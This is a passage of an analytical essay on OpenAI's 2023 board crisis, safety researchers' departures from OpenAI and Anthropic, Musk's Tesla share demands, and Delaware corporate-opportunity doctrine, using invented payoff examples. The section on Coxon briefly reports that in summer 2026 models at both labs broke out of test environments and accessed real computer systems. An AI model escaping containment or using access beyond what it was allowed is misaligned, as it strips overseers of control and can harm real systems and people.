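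Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo at the outside directors' request and sent it as a disappearing email because he worried that it might leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions. In the memo, he accused Altman of lying and of creating an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence", according to Piedmont Exedra (2026). Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer. Sutskever admitted in his deposition that he had not checked several of her stories with the people involved.

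The outside directors had their own complaints. Toner told the court that there was "no one single cause", but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Fortune, 2026). She and McCauley had learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter, according to GeekWire. *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* reports that McCauley also testified that Altman had wrongly told colleagues OpenAI's lawyers saw no need for an internal safety board to review GPT-4 Turbo. Altman denies trying to deceive the board.

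Safety was therefore part of the dispute, because directors who can't believe the chief executive can't know whether the lab is following its safety procedures. But Field (2026), in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, reports that Murati described her own concerns as "completely management related". Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, saw a personal conflict, and wrote in an email that weekend that Sutskever had been "increasingly at odds with his boss" (Internal Tech Emails, *The fate of civilization is at stake*, 2026).

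### From dismissal to settlement

On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders signed the document dismissing Altman and told Murati that she would be interim chief executive. They told Altman at noon on Friday and published a statement that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Brockman from the board. Within hours he resigned from the company, as did Jakub Pachocki, who led OpenAI's research, and a few others. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, but its executives heard the news only 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did. Scott wrote that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign too. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that she and other directors heard the two men were phoning staff to say there had been "an evil coup".

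On Saturday, Microsoft's lawyers drew up the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. The board was also looking for alternatives. Reports at the time said only that Dario Amodei had turned down a merger between OpenAI and Anthropic, but Sutskever recalled more interest. He testified that Toner told the board of a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership, though he did not know which side had made it. Anthropic's leaders sounded excited on a call with the board but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended very quickly. Drew, a reporter for The Information, notes that the deal could have put Amodei in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea but remembered the other directors as much more supportive.

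OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed without Altman and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. As Sutskever recalled, Toner replied that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission.

Altman and Brockman negotiated at OpenAI's offices on Sunday. By then Murati had changed sides and was trying to rehire Altman. Field describes 78 text messages that the two exchanged between Sunday evening and Monday morning. When Altman asked whether to send the board a letter from the employees, Murati answered that it "wouldn't matter", because the directors "don't care if everyone quits". The directors replaced her that night with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, then announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and his team. Meyer (2023) reported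 the next morning in *OpenAI implosion provides high drama* that Altman and Brockman "now work for Microsoft", but neither took the job.

On Monday 20 November, employees sent the board a letter demanding that all the directors resign and that Altman and Brockman return. They threatened to leave for the new Microsoft subsidiary otherwise. Murati signed first, and Sutskever signed too, although he was one of the directors. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023), in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*, reported that he said he "deeply regrets" his part in the dismissal. At the trial he called his reversal "a Hail Mary", a desperate attempt to keep OpenAI from falling apart. Murati texted Scott that the board was close to resigning because Sutskever had signed.

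The two sides spent Tuesday arguing about who would replace the directors. Late that evening in California, already 22 November on the East Coast, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. The new board consisted of former Salesforce executive Bret Taylor, former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and D'Angelo. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back, and Altman agreed to an internal investigation.

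### When it is safe to sign

An employee who signed such a letter alone would have taken a serious risk, because the directors could have ignored it and would have known who wanted them gone. If nearly everyone signed, not signing became risky, since Altman would return and could see whose names were missing. Toner said in 2024 that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support him. Game theorists call this a coordination game. Everyone signing and no one signing are both stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what people expect their colleagues to do.

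Suppose, using invented numbers, that an employee's job and shares are worth 10 to her if the letter succeeds and she has signed it, but 8 if it succeeds without her signature. If it fails, she has 4 if she didn't sign, but only 1 if she signed and now has to look for other work. If p is the chance that the letter succeeds, she should sign when 10p + 1(1 − p) is greater than 8p + 4(1 − p), or when p is above 0.6.

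| Employee's choice | Letter succeeds | Letter fails |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps quiet | 8 | 4 |
| Signs, with no offer from Microsoft | 10 | 1 |
| Signs, and gives Microsoft an even chance of keeping its word | 10 | 3.5 |
| Signs, and is sure that Microsoft will hire her | 10 | 6 |

Microsoft's offer changed what happened to her if the letter failed. If she was sure of a job there on similar terms, worth 6, she did better by signing regardless of what her colleagues did, so there was no coordination problem. If she thought Microsoft had only a 50% chance of keeping its word, she would sign once p exceeded 0.2.

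The staff also had money at stake. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was leading a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the deal in doubt. The deal gave the staff as a group a strong reason to want him back, but it gave each employee much less reason to sign, since one signature among hundreds was unlikely to decide the matter and she could sell her shares after his return whether or not she signed. In the table, both the 10 and the 8 include the proceeds from the sale.

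The sale had more effect on what she could expect if she kept quiet and the board won. If Thrive had promised to buy the shares whoever ran OpenAI, that outcome might have been worth 6 instead of 4. Without an offer from Microsoft, she would then have signed only if p were above about 0.71. Because the sale was under threat, staying with the board was worth less, so she had less to lose by signing.

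Employees could also see support building among their colleagues before deciding whether to sign. Hundreds posted hearts online to back Altman's return, and many wrote that "OpenAI is nothing without its people". Then Mira Murati, whom the board had first named interim CEO, put her name at the top of the letter, and Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman, also signed. By then, few people could have expected only a handful of signatures.

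### Would they have gone?

Microsoft could probably have hired OpenAI's staff. Nadella confirmed in a deposition that the company had estimated the cost of absorbing the team at roughly $25 billion, enough to match their pay and unvested shares. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that he acknowledged at the trial offering up to $29 billion. These figures average $32 million to $38 million for each of the 770 employees, although senior people would presumably have received far more. The total was still only about a third of OpenAI's value in the planned share sale.

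OpenAI's staff would also have left less behind than most departing researchers do, because Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and already had an exclusive licence to its technology. Under California law, OpenAI could not have made them wait before starting at Microsoft.

The terms were less certain than the headline price. The estimate covered unvested shares, so the shares employees already owned would have lost value as staff left OpenAI. Microsoft had also worked out the plan in a weekend. Nadella said that hiring everyone was "definitely not my preferred thing", but better than seeing them "go to our competition". According to Courthouse News, he wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or xAI. Fortune (2023) reported that Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, was already offering to match the pay of anyone who left. Microsoft therefore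 had good reason to honor its offer, even though it hoped it would not have to.

The signers' intentions are harder to judge, because they had written that they might resign, not that they would. Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher, told the jury that she signed the threat to join Microsoft only because she feared that her colleagues would otherwise end up there, and she thought Microsoft would care even less about safety. Others may have had the same reason, so probably fewer people were ready to leave than signed.

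The threat could be credible even if the board doubted some of the signers. Pachocki and others had resigned before Microsoft made its public offer, and dozens more employees announced they were leaving when Shear took over. Leaving is also a coordination game, because a researcher whose team has gone has little reason to stay. If a third of the staff had left, including the senior researchers, many of the reluctant signers would probably have followed.

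### A board that could dismiss Altman but not keep the staff

OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of directors remove another director without notice or a formal meeting. No investor had a vote, and McCauley said she had understood the organisation to be "structured to resist pressure from investors". The board held what Grossman and Hart call residual control rights, so it could decide who ran OpenAI and what happened to its models. But much of OpenAI's value depended on people who could resign.

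The board should nevertheless have been unusually hard to threaten. An ordinary owner loses money when staff walk out, but OpenAI's outside directors had a duty to its mission of making AI benefit humanity, regardless of the share price. If they thought Altman's leadership endangered that mission, they could accept the company's collapse, and Toner's reply to the executives suggests she was prepared to.

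Microsoft's offer weakened this position, because if OpenAI collapsed, the same people would build the same kind of models inside a company that answered to shareholders, with no nonprofit board above them. Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the mission, according to Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*. She also said it "significantly increased the credibility" of the staff's threat and gave Altman more leverage.

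Suppose a director scores the possible outcomes by how well they serve the mission. She gives 8 to OpenAI keeping its staff under a new chief executive, 5 to the team scattering across the industry, 3 to Altman returning under a new board, and 1 to the whole team moving to Microsoft. If a walkout would only scatter the team, she should hold firm, because 8 and 5 are both better than 3. If the whole team can move to Microsoft, she should hold firm only if she thinks the chance that the staff are bluffing is greater than two in seven, or about 29 per cent. At exactly two in seven, holding firm has an expected score of 8 × 2/7 + 1 × 5/7 = 3, the same as letting Altman return.

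Some people think the board should have taken that gamble. The board would have kept OpenAI's name and models, the move to Microsoft would have taken time, and signers like Campbell might have stayed. A director who thought Altman was dangerous could also rate his return below 3. But the directors would have had to be confident that a threat signed by 97 per cent of the staff was largely a bluff. If they were wrong, the result would have been the outcome that worried Campbell most.

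Another explanation for the board's defeat is that it explained the firing badly. While Altman and Brockman were giving the staff their own version of events, the board's public statement gave them no examples of what Altman had done. Nadella said he never got a specific reason either, and called the board's handling of it "amateur city". Sutskever, who had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, later described the process as rushed and the board as inexperienced.

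Murati could have told employees that some of the complaints came from Altman's own senior managers. Toner testified that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in doing so, and that she was waiting to see which way the wind would blow but "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati apparently wanted the board to justify its decision before she defended it. If she and Sutskever had defended the dismissal on Friday, employees would have had less reason to expect everyone else to sign. Better communication might therefore have prevented the threat, but it would have helped much less by Monday, when most of the staff had already committed themselves.

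People also disagree about whether the staff acted out of loyalty or for money. Loyalty is the better explanation for those who resigned on Friday, before Microsoft had offered to replace their shares. Sutskever testified that he was not worried about losing his equity. For most of the others, loyalty to Altman, attachment to their work and the value of their shares were all reasons to sign, so it is hard to tell from their signatures which motive was strongest.

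### What changed afterwards

The staff did not get everything they had demanded. D'Angelo kept his seat, and Altman stayed off the board for several months. Altman also had to accept Summers, whom Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, considered "too risky". Altman texted Microsoft's executives, "it's bullshit but i want to save this", then asked whether they could accept it.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 the board announced that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined as a director along with three new members. OpenAI released no written report, so outsiders cannot compare the firm's findings with Sutskever's memo.

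Safety expertise mattered less in choosing the new directors than it had on the old board. Nadella told the court that he had suggested mostly business leaders because he "didn't think the challenge was safety". Campbell worried that the replacements did not have "the same kind of safety experience" as the people who left. OpenAI has since added Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who studies the safety of AI models, to the board.

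Microsoft gained influence over OpenAI's board but no vote on it. Its executives vetted board candidates by text message, and GeekWire reports that they objected to Diane Greene, who used to run Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella had suggested, joined the board in 2024. GeekWire reports that Nadella testified that Altman's side had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored them. The board was legally free to do so, but Microsoft had just shown that it could hire the entire staff if the talks failed. Microsoft also took a non-voting observer's seat on the board, which it gave up in July 2024.

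The outcome suited Microsoft well, as Meyer (2023) argued in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*. Microsoft kept its main AI supplier without paying $25 billion for the staff. Thrive's purchase of employee shares also went ahead. Musk alleged in his lawsuit that Microsoft had helped engineer a takeover of the board, but the court never ruled on that claim.

Some of what people blame on the crisis began earlier. Microsoft had held an effective veto over OpenAI's "major decisions", including changes to its structure, since 2019. Murati noted in 2022 that the goal staff mentioned most was $100 million in revenue, and a year before Altman's dismissal, OpenAI launched ChatGPT without telling its board. The crisis may have contributed to the departures of safety staff in 2024 and the restructuring of 2025, but it can't fully explain either, since OpenAI was already becoming more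 commercial and needed ever more capital.

The immediate effect on competition was small. A merger with Anthropic would have left one fewer leading lab, and a mass move to Microsoft would have put OpenAI's team inside one of the world's largest companies. The settlement avoided both outcomes, although Sutskever and Murati later left to found their own labs.

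## Safety staff who left OpenAI and Anthropic

The employees who brought Altman back could threaten that nearly the whole company would leave. The safety researchers who resigned from OpenAI over the following year, and later from Anthropic, had no such power. Most wanted policy changes, such as more computing power for safety research or slower releases. A lab can keep training and selling models for quite some time without them, and it may even release models sooner.

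These researchers could, however, publicly explain why they left. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety researcher's departure lowers a lab's value by 1 if she leaves quietly, but by 6 if she criticises the lab afterwards, because customers, regulators and potential recruits listen. To keep her, the lab would agree to a policy that lowers its value by 4 only if it expected her to speak out. It would refuse a policy that lowers its value by 20 in either case. Many of those who resigned in protest were no longer bargaining, since they had already argued for a policy inside the lab and lost.

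### The superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI formed a "superalignment" team under Sutskever and Jan Leike, its head of alignment (the work of making AI models do what people intend). The team had four years to work out how to control AI far more intelligent than people, and OpenAI promised it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by that July. This amount would not grow with the company, so if OpenAI's computing power increased fivefold, the team's share would fall to 4 per cent. OpenAI published no timetable for handing over the computing power, and nobody outside the company could check whether the team received it.

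The team, which had about 20 members, apparently never got what OpenAI had promised. Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune in May 2024 that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

Sutskever and Leike both announced that month that they were leaving OpenAI. Sutskever did not criticise the company, and soon founded a new lab, Safe Superintelligence. Leike, however, wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. He also wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, until they reached a "breaking point", and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

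OpenAI dissolved the team within days and moved the remaining members into other research groups. Leike joined Anthropic before the end of May to work on the same problem. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had taken over some of Leike's responsibilities, followed him in August, although he said a lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving.

The clearest effect of Leike's resignation was on a competitor's staff. Two weeks after he left, OpenAI's board set up a safety and security committee. The timing suggests that the departures contributed to the decision, but Altman sat on the committee at first, and OpenAI did not revive Leike's team or renew its promise to give the team computing power.

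Other researchers kept leaving. Daniel Kokotajlo had resigned that April because he no longer trusted OpenAI to act responsibly as it approached AGI. In August, he told Fortune (2024) that about 16 of roughly 30 people working on AGI safety remained. He could not speak for everyone who had left, but he described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on AGI's risks, and said OpenAI's communications and lobbying departments had growing influence over what they could publish.

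### OpenAI's exit agreements

When Kokotajlo resigned, he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, which required departing employees to promise never to criticise the company and to keep that promise secret. Those who refused to sign, or who later broke the agreement, could lose their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. Company documents also allowed OpenAI to exclude former employees from the occasional events at which they could sell their shares. Kokotajlo was ready to give up shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

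Such a clause means that departing staff risk losing money if they keep their freedom to criticise the lab. Suppose a researcher who is leaving has vested shares worth 10 and values that freedom at 3. She signs if she thinks refusing carries more than a 30 per cent chance of losing the shares, so she may sign even if she thinks the lab is probably bluffing. OpenAI said that it had never taken back anyone's vested shares, but the clause could silence people even if the company never enforced it.

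Leaving also becomes harder for someone who can't accept a lifelong ban on criticism, because she must either give up her shares or stay and put off the decision. Her objections inside the lab carry less weight too. In the earlier example, the lab accepted a policy that meant a loss of 4 because it feared a public departure that would mean a loss of 6. If the lab expects the clause to keep her quiet, her departure would mean a loss of only 1, so it can ignore her. The secrecy also misled outsiders, who could easily take a former employee's silence to mean that she had no complaints.

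Kelsey Piper described OpenAI's exit terms in Vox on 17 May 2024, the day Leike explained his resignation. Altman wrote the next day that he was embarrassed, that he had not known the terms let OpenAI cancel former employees' vested shares, and that it would not do so. Piper then published company documents that gave OpenAI this power and bore his signature, though he may have signed them without reading the relevant pages. On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It also released them from their promise not to criticise the company, unless the promise was mutual.

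OpenAI had given way in about a week, and no other departure described here had such a definite effect on a lab's policy. By then OpenAI had little to lose by conceding. Once the public knew about the agreements, a former employee's silence did little to protect the company's reputation, and defending the agreements damaged it further. The change covered the terms on which people left and did not limit the models OpenAI could build. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, called on all labs to drop such agreements and protect staff who raise concerns. California later did part of this through a whistleblower law.

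### Later departures

Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's "AGI readiness" team, left in October 2024. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, says the team's task was to think about policies that would help both the company and society. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, Brundage wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI and cited limits on what he could publish as one reason for leaving. He also disagreed with Altman over China, arguing that labs were more likely to cut corners on safety if they saw the competition as zero-sum. OpenAI broke up his team. He later founded AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent safety audits of frontier labs.

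Rosie Campbell, who had worked with Brundage, resigned a few weeks later. Futurism's *I’ve been unsettled by some of the shifts over the last year* quotes her farewell message, in which she regretted "the loss of so many people who shaped our culture". PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity* reports that she and Brundage had both concluded they could do more from outside.

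Steven Adler, another safety researcher, had left at about the same time and explained why on X in January 2025. He thought the labs were "stuck in a really bad equilibrium", because even a lab that wanted to develop AGI responsibly faced competitors who could cut corners to catch up. If he was right, changing one lab's policy would not help much, and OpenAI could have offered him little to make him stay.

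Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) recounts that Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher, left Anthropic in February 2026 with a two-page letter warning that "the world is in peril". He did not ask Anthropic for any particular change. Two weeks later the company dropped its commitment to pause, though nothing public connects the two events. In the same week that Sharma left, Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI over its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. She argued in the New York Times that advertising based on what people tell the chatbot about their fears, illnesses and beliefs could be used to manipulate them, but OpenAI went ahead with the advertisements.

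In March, Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over its agreement with the Pentagon. AInauten's *OpenAI Robotics Lead Caitlin Kalinowski Resigns, Citing Surveillance and Lethal Autonomy Concerns* summarises her post on X as a refusal to work on technology that could be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. In her own, milder wording, she accepted that AI had a role in national security but thought these questions had deserved more deliberation before OpenAI announced the deal. OpenAI replied that the agreement ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and her resignation had no visible effect on it.

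Not everyone who leaves a safety job is protesting. When Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, left in 2026, Gizmodo compared the company's safety leaders to the drummers in the fictional rock band Spinal Tap, who keep having to be replaced. The turnover is striking, but some of these people may have wanted another job, and we can't tell from names and dates alone who left because they objected to something.

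### Coxon and Robinson

In summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and accessed real computer systems. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He had worked at both labs on pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. The Brussels Times' *They're 'playing with our lives'* (2026) reports that he had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic that year in search of a more cautious lab, and that he was now quitting the industry.

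Coxon wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Congress has not passed one, and the Trump administration opposes the idea. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that on the day Coxon resigned, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could not pause because China would not.

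Within a month of Coxon's posts, Amodei had called for the industry to slow down and Altman had backed him. The posts made it harder for the two leaders to say nothing, but the summer's incidents probably did more to change their minds. The incidents had led OpenAI to pause part of its model development. Two days before Coxon resigned, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had also written that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

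David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI drew less attention, but he had been more closely involved in the company's safety rules. He explained his decision in an essay in The Atlantic at the start of October. 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, says that he led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model releases. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes his view that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error". He thought this approach had become too dangerous as the models grew more capable.

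Robinson did not think better rules would be enough. *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (Simon, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI's "culture is broken". He pointed to nuclear power stations as a model, because their layers of backup and slow, careful planning keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring. OpenAI did not say it was taking these steps because of Robinson. Earlier that week, it had also cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model failed the company's own safety tests.

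### Should they have stayed?

Part of the case for leaving is that outsiders, who can't watch a lab at work, can learn about it from who quits. Matias (2026) called Robinson one of the most pragmatic people he knew and wrote that people should take notice when someone like that finds a problem "too endemic to solve from the inside". Suppose a pragmatic employee has a 30 per cent chance of resigning in protest if the lab is careless and a 5 per cent chance if it is careful. An outsider who had thought the lab equally likely to be careless or careful should, on hearing of the resignation, put the probability that it is careless at about 86 per cent. If the employee instead quarrels with every employer, and the chances are 50 and 40 per cent, the probability is only about 56 per cent.

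爱范儿 reports that some readers of Robinson's essay thought people who quit AI labs on grounds of conscience should have to disclose how many shares they hold and how many they have sold. They have a point, because someone who has already made a fortune gives up less by resigning than Kokotajlo was prepared to give up. But a critic's finances don't affect whether the criticism is true, and a former employee who still owns shares loses money if the criticism hurts the lab.

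People who leave can also publish freely, advise legislators or strengthen a more careful lab. If enough of them do, a lab that behaves badly will find it harder to recruit. But the lab they leave has fewer people who will object to the next risky decision. Their colleagues may then find it harder to stay, as Campbell did after Brundage left and OpenAI broke up the team. Losing one person with authority matters a great deal when few safety staff have it. Aleksander Mądry led OpenAI's work on catastrophic risks until the company reassigned him in 2024. A former senior OpenAI employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety-focused role with real authority.

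Some employees have spoken out without resigning. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. He said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. In February 2026 employees of OpenAI and Google put pressure on their own employers by signing an open letter supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of AI.

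But speaking up from inside can be risky. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the researchers accused the company of putting corporate interests ahead of safety. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. Joshua Achiam, who had left the company in July, accepted that safety researchers can't have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets, but thought OpenAI should say what kind of information had justified such a drastic step. Unless it does, outsiders can't tell whether it punished dissent or enforced a reasonable security rule. Either way, OpenAI's remaining researchers may become more cautious.

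The effect of a departure depends largely on the person's job. Coxon helped to make models more capable, so his departure did not reduce Anthropic's safety research, and if he was hard to replace, it slowed the company slightly. When Robinson left, OpenAI lost someone who wrote its safety rules and knew how well it followed them. Leike could continue his research at Anthropic, but OpenAI no longer benefited from it in the same way. At OpenAI he had his own team and a public promise of computing power, which put him in about as good a position to work from inside as any safety researcher. He still could not get the chips, so a junior researcher in the same lab could hardly expect to do better by staying.

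Counting known successes can't settle whether safety researchers achieve more by leaving or by staying, because the successes of those who stay often go unreported. If a researcher persuades her manager to delay a release by a month, the lab usually has no reason to announce it, and she may not be free to mention it. A resignation letter, by contrast, can reach millions of people in a day. The public record therefore makes leaving look more effective, relative to staying, than it is. But it also omits many failures of staying, such as objections that a manager overruled and nobody mentioned again. A researcher deciding whether to leave may learn more from what happened to the last few objections in her own lab than from the famous resignations.

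## Tesla, xAI and the threat to build AI elsewhere

On 15 January 2024, Elon Musk wrote on X that he was "uncomfortable growing Tesla to be a leader in AI & robotics" without about 25 per cent of the votes. Unless he got them, he "would prefer to build products outside of Tesla". Musk ran Tesla, which develops driverless cars and humanoid robots, but he could already build AI at his other company, xAI. No other founder in the field has made an exit threat so openly. Musk was still bargaining when he made his, whereas most of the safety researchers who resigned from OpenAI and Anthropic had stopped bargaining by the time they left.

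Musk had incorporated xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He announced the lab that July with eleven co-founders, several of them from DeepMind and OpenAI. A week later, an analyst asked whether xAI would compete with Tesla's own AI work or make it more valuable, and Musk said the latter (Chan and Lew, 2024, *Musk wants 25% voting control of Tesla*).

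Musk held almost 13 per cent of Tesla when he made the threat. He had sold nearly $40 billion of its shares in 2022 to help pay for Twitter, so he was partly asking to regain votes he had sold. He said he wanted enough to be influential, "but not so much that I can't be overturned". Certain changes to Tesla's rules needed the support of two-thirds of all its shares, and unvoted shares in effect counted against a change, so a quarter of the votes would have given him close to a veto over those changes.

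### Tesla's offers

Two weeks after the post, a Delaware judge cancelled Musk's 2018 Tesla pay award of options on about 304 million shares. Shareholders voted that June to ratify the award, but the judge stood by her decision. In early 2025 Tesla asked two directors, Kathleen Wilson-Thompson and board chair Robyn Denholm, to find another way to keep him.

Tesla's board began by approving an interim award of 96 million shares to Musk on 3 August 2025. Under the terms in the company's *Form 8-K* (2025), he would pay $23.34 a share, or about $2.2 billion, for stock then worth about $29 billion. He would have to stay for two years, as chief executive or in a senior job in product development or operations, and keep the shares for five. According to Semafor's *Tesla gives Musk $29B to keep his ‘energies focused’* (2025), the award would raise his share of the votes to about 16 per cent.

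In September the board proposed a much larger plan of up to 423 million shares, or about 12 per cent of the company. To earn all of them, Musk would have to raise Tesla's market value from about $1 trillion to $8.5 trillion and meet goals such as putting a million robotaxis and a million robots into use. He could vote the shares as he earned them but could not sell them for at least seven and a half years.

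Denholm defended the plan in newspaper interviews, which Tesla reprinted in its *Schedule 14A* (2025). She and Wilson-Thompson had met Musk ten times. He had raised the possibility of leaving unless he received his 2018 pay in full and assurances about reaching 25 per cent of the votes. He would not accept restrictions on his work for other companies. Denholm called his departure "a real possibility".

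In a letter to shareholders on 27 October, reproduced in Tesla's *Schedule 14A* (2025), she again warned that without the plan "we run the risk that he gives up his executive position". On CNBC that day she said the committee would have given Musk votes without the money if it could, but a company can create shares with extra votes only before it goes public. A presenter asked whether Tesla, then worth more than $1.4 trillion, would be worth half as much without Musk. Denholm said it was "very hard to tell", though much of his bargaining power depended on the answer.

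Musk told investors that he didn't want to build a "robot army" at Tesla and then lose his job because of ISS and Glass Lewis, two firms that advise large shareholders on how to vote. Glass Lewis' *Proxy Paper* (2025) had recommended rejecting the plan as "excessively dilutive". Musk was allowed to vote his own shares, and on 6 November shareholders approved the plan with more than 75 per cent of the votes cast.

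Six weeks later, on 19 December, the Delaware Supreme Court also restored Musk's 2018 award (Sherman and Neely, 2025, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Recission of Musk’s 2018 Equity Award*). Under the terms of the interim award, that ruling should have cancelled those 96 million shares. Based on the share counts in Glass Lewis' report, the restored options would give Musk about 20 per cent of Tesla, and the full 2025 plan would take him to about 29 per cent. Both figures are before any share sales to pay tax. The court therefore gave him much of the increase he had demanded, as payment for work he had already done.

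### What Tesla received in return

Musk's threat to build AI products outside Tesla was credible. He had money and a working lab, he had left OpenAI in 2018, and he could carry out the threat while remaining Tesla's chief executive. He had not threatened to leave Tesla completely at that point, and such a threat would have been doubtful, because his shares were worth about $90 billion in January 2024 and a complete break would probably have cut their value sharply.

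Suppose a new AI product would be worth 100 at any company, and Musk owns 13 per cent of Tesla and 50 per cent of a private lab. His share of the product would be worth 13 at Tesla and 50 at the lab, so Tesla would have to make it almost four times as valuable as the lab could for him to do as well by building it there. If he owned 25 per cent of Tesla, it would only have to make the product twice as valuable. Giving him more shares therefore weakens his incentive to build AI elsewhere but doesn't remove it, and it reduces the other shareholders' stake in Tesla from 87 per cent to 75.

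Tesla did not get a ban on Musk running a competing AI company, which would have dealt with the temptation directly. The interim award left him free to start new businesses (Wealth Professional, *Tesla writes a US$29 billion cheque to keep Musk behind the wheel*). In their letter announcing it, the two directors acknowledged that the other demands on his time were "extensive and wide-ranging" (quoted in electrive, *Tesla grants Elon Musk $29bn in shares to secure long-term leadership*, 2025). Tesla did obtain assurances that he would wind down his political activity. Beyond that, it made the interim award conditional on two years of service and the second award conditional on results.

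Denholm defends the second by arguing that Musk gets nothing if he misses the targets, and that he can't hit them without concentrating on Tesla. That is a fair answer to the complaint that Tesla might pay him for failure, but it doesn't explain why Musk, who already owned a large part of the company, needed another 12 per cent as an incentive to grow it.

Musk mainly wanted control, and he gave safety as a reason. Denholm said he wanted enough votes "so that bad things can't happen with the AI". Yet none of the plan's goals concerns safety, and several reward him for deploying robots and driverless taxis. Extra votes would help him resist directors who wanted him to slow down as much as they would help him stop a reckless successor.

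Musk's share award would dilute Tesla's other shareholders. If he earns all 423 million shares, an investor who owned 1 per cent of Tesla would own about 0.89 per cent, though the company would be worth several times as much. At the November meeting, shareholders cast more votes for investing in xAI than against it, with many abstentions. In January 2026 Tesla agreed to invest about $2 billion in xAI, buying a share of the AI that Musk had chosen to build outside Tesla.

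### When an opportunity belongs to the company

The corporate opportunity doctrine may limit an executive's freedom to start other companies even if their contract doesn't. The law of the state where a company is incorporated generally governs what its directors and officers owe it, wherever they work. Delaware's version of the doctrine matters most because OpenAI, Anthropic and many other American companies are incorporated there, as Tesla was until June 2024.

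The leading case, Guth v. Loft (1939), concerned Pepsi-Cola. Charles Guth was president of Loft, which sold sweets and soft drinks in its own shops and was unhappy with the price it paid for Coca-Cola. In 1931 he had the chance to acquire the formula and trademark of Pepsi, which had gone bankrupt. He took it for himself and his family's company, then built up the business with Loft's money, premises and staff. The Delaware Supreme Court made him hand over his Pepsi shares to Loft. Loft did not have to prove that Guth's dealings had lost it money, because the remedy was meant to take away whatever a disloyal officer had gained.

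Broz v. Cellular Information Systems (1996) turned the rule into four questions about an opportunity that a director or officer has taken:

- Could the company afford it?
- Was it in the company's line of business?
- Did the company have an interest in it, or a reasonable expectation of getting it?
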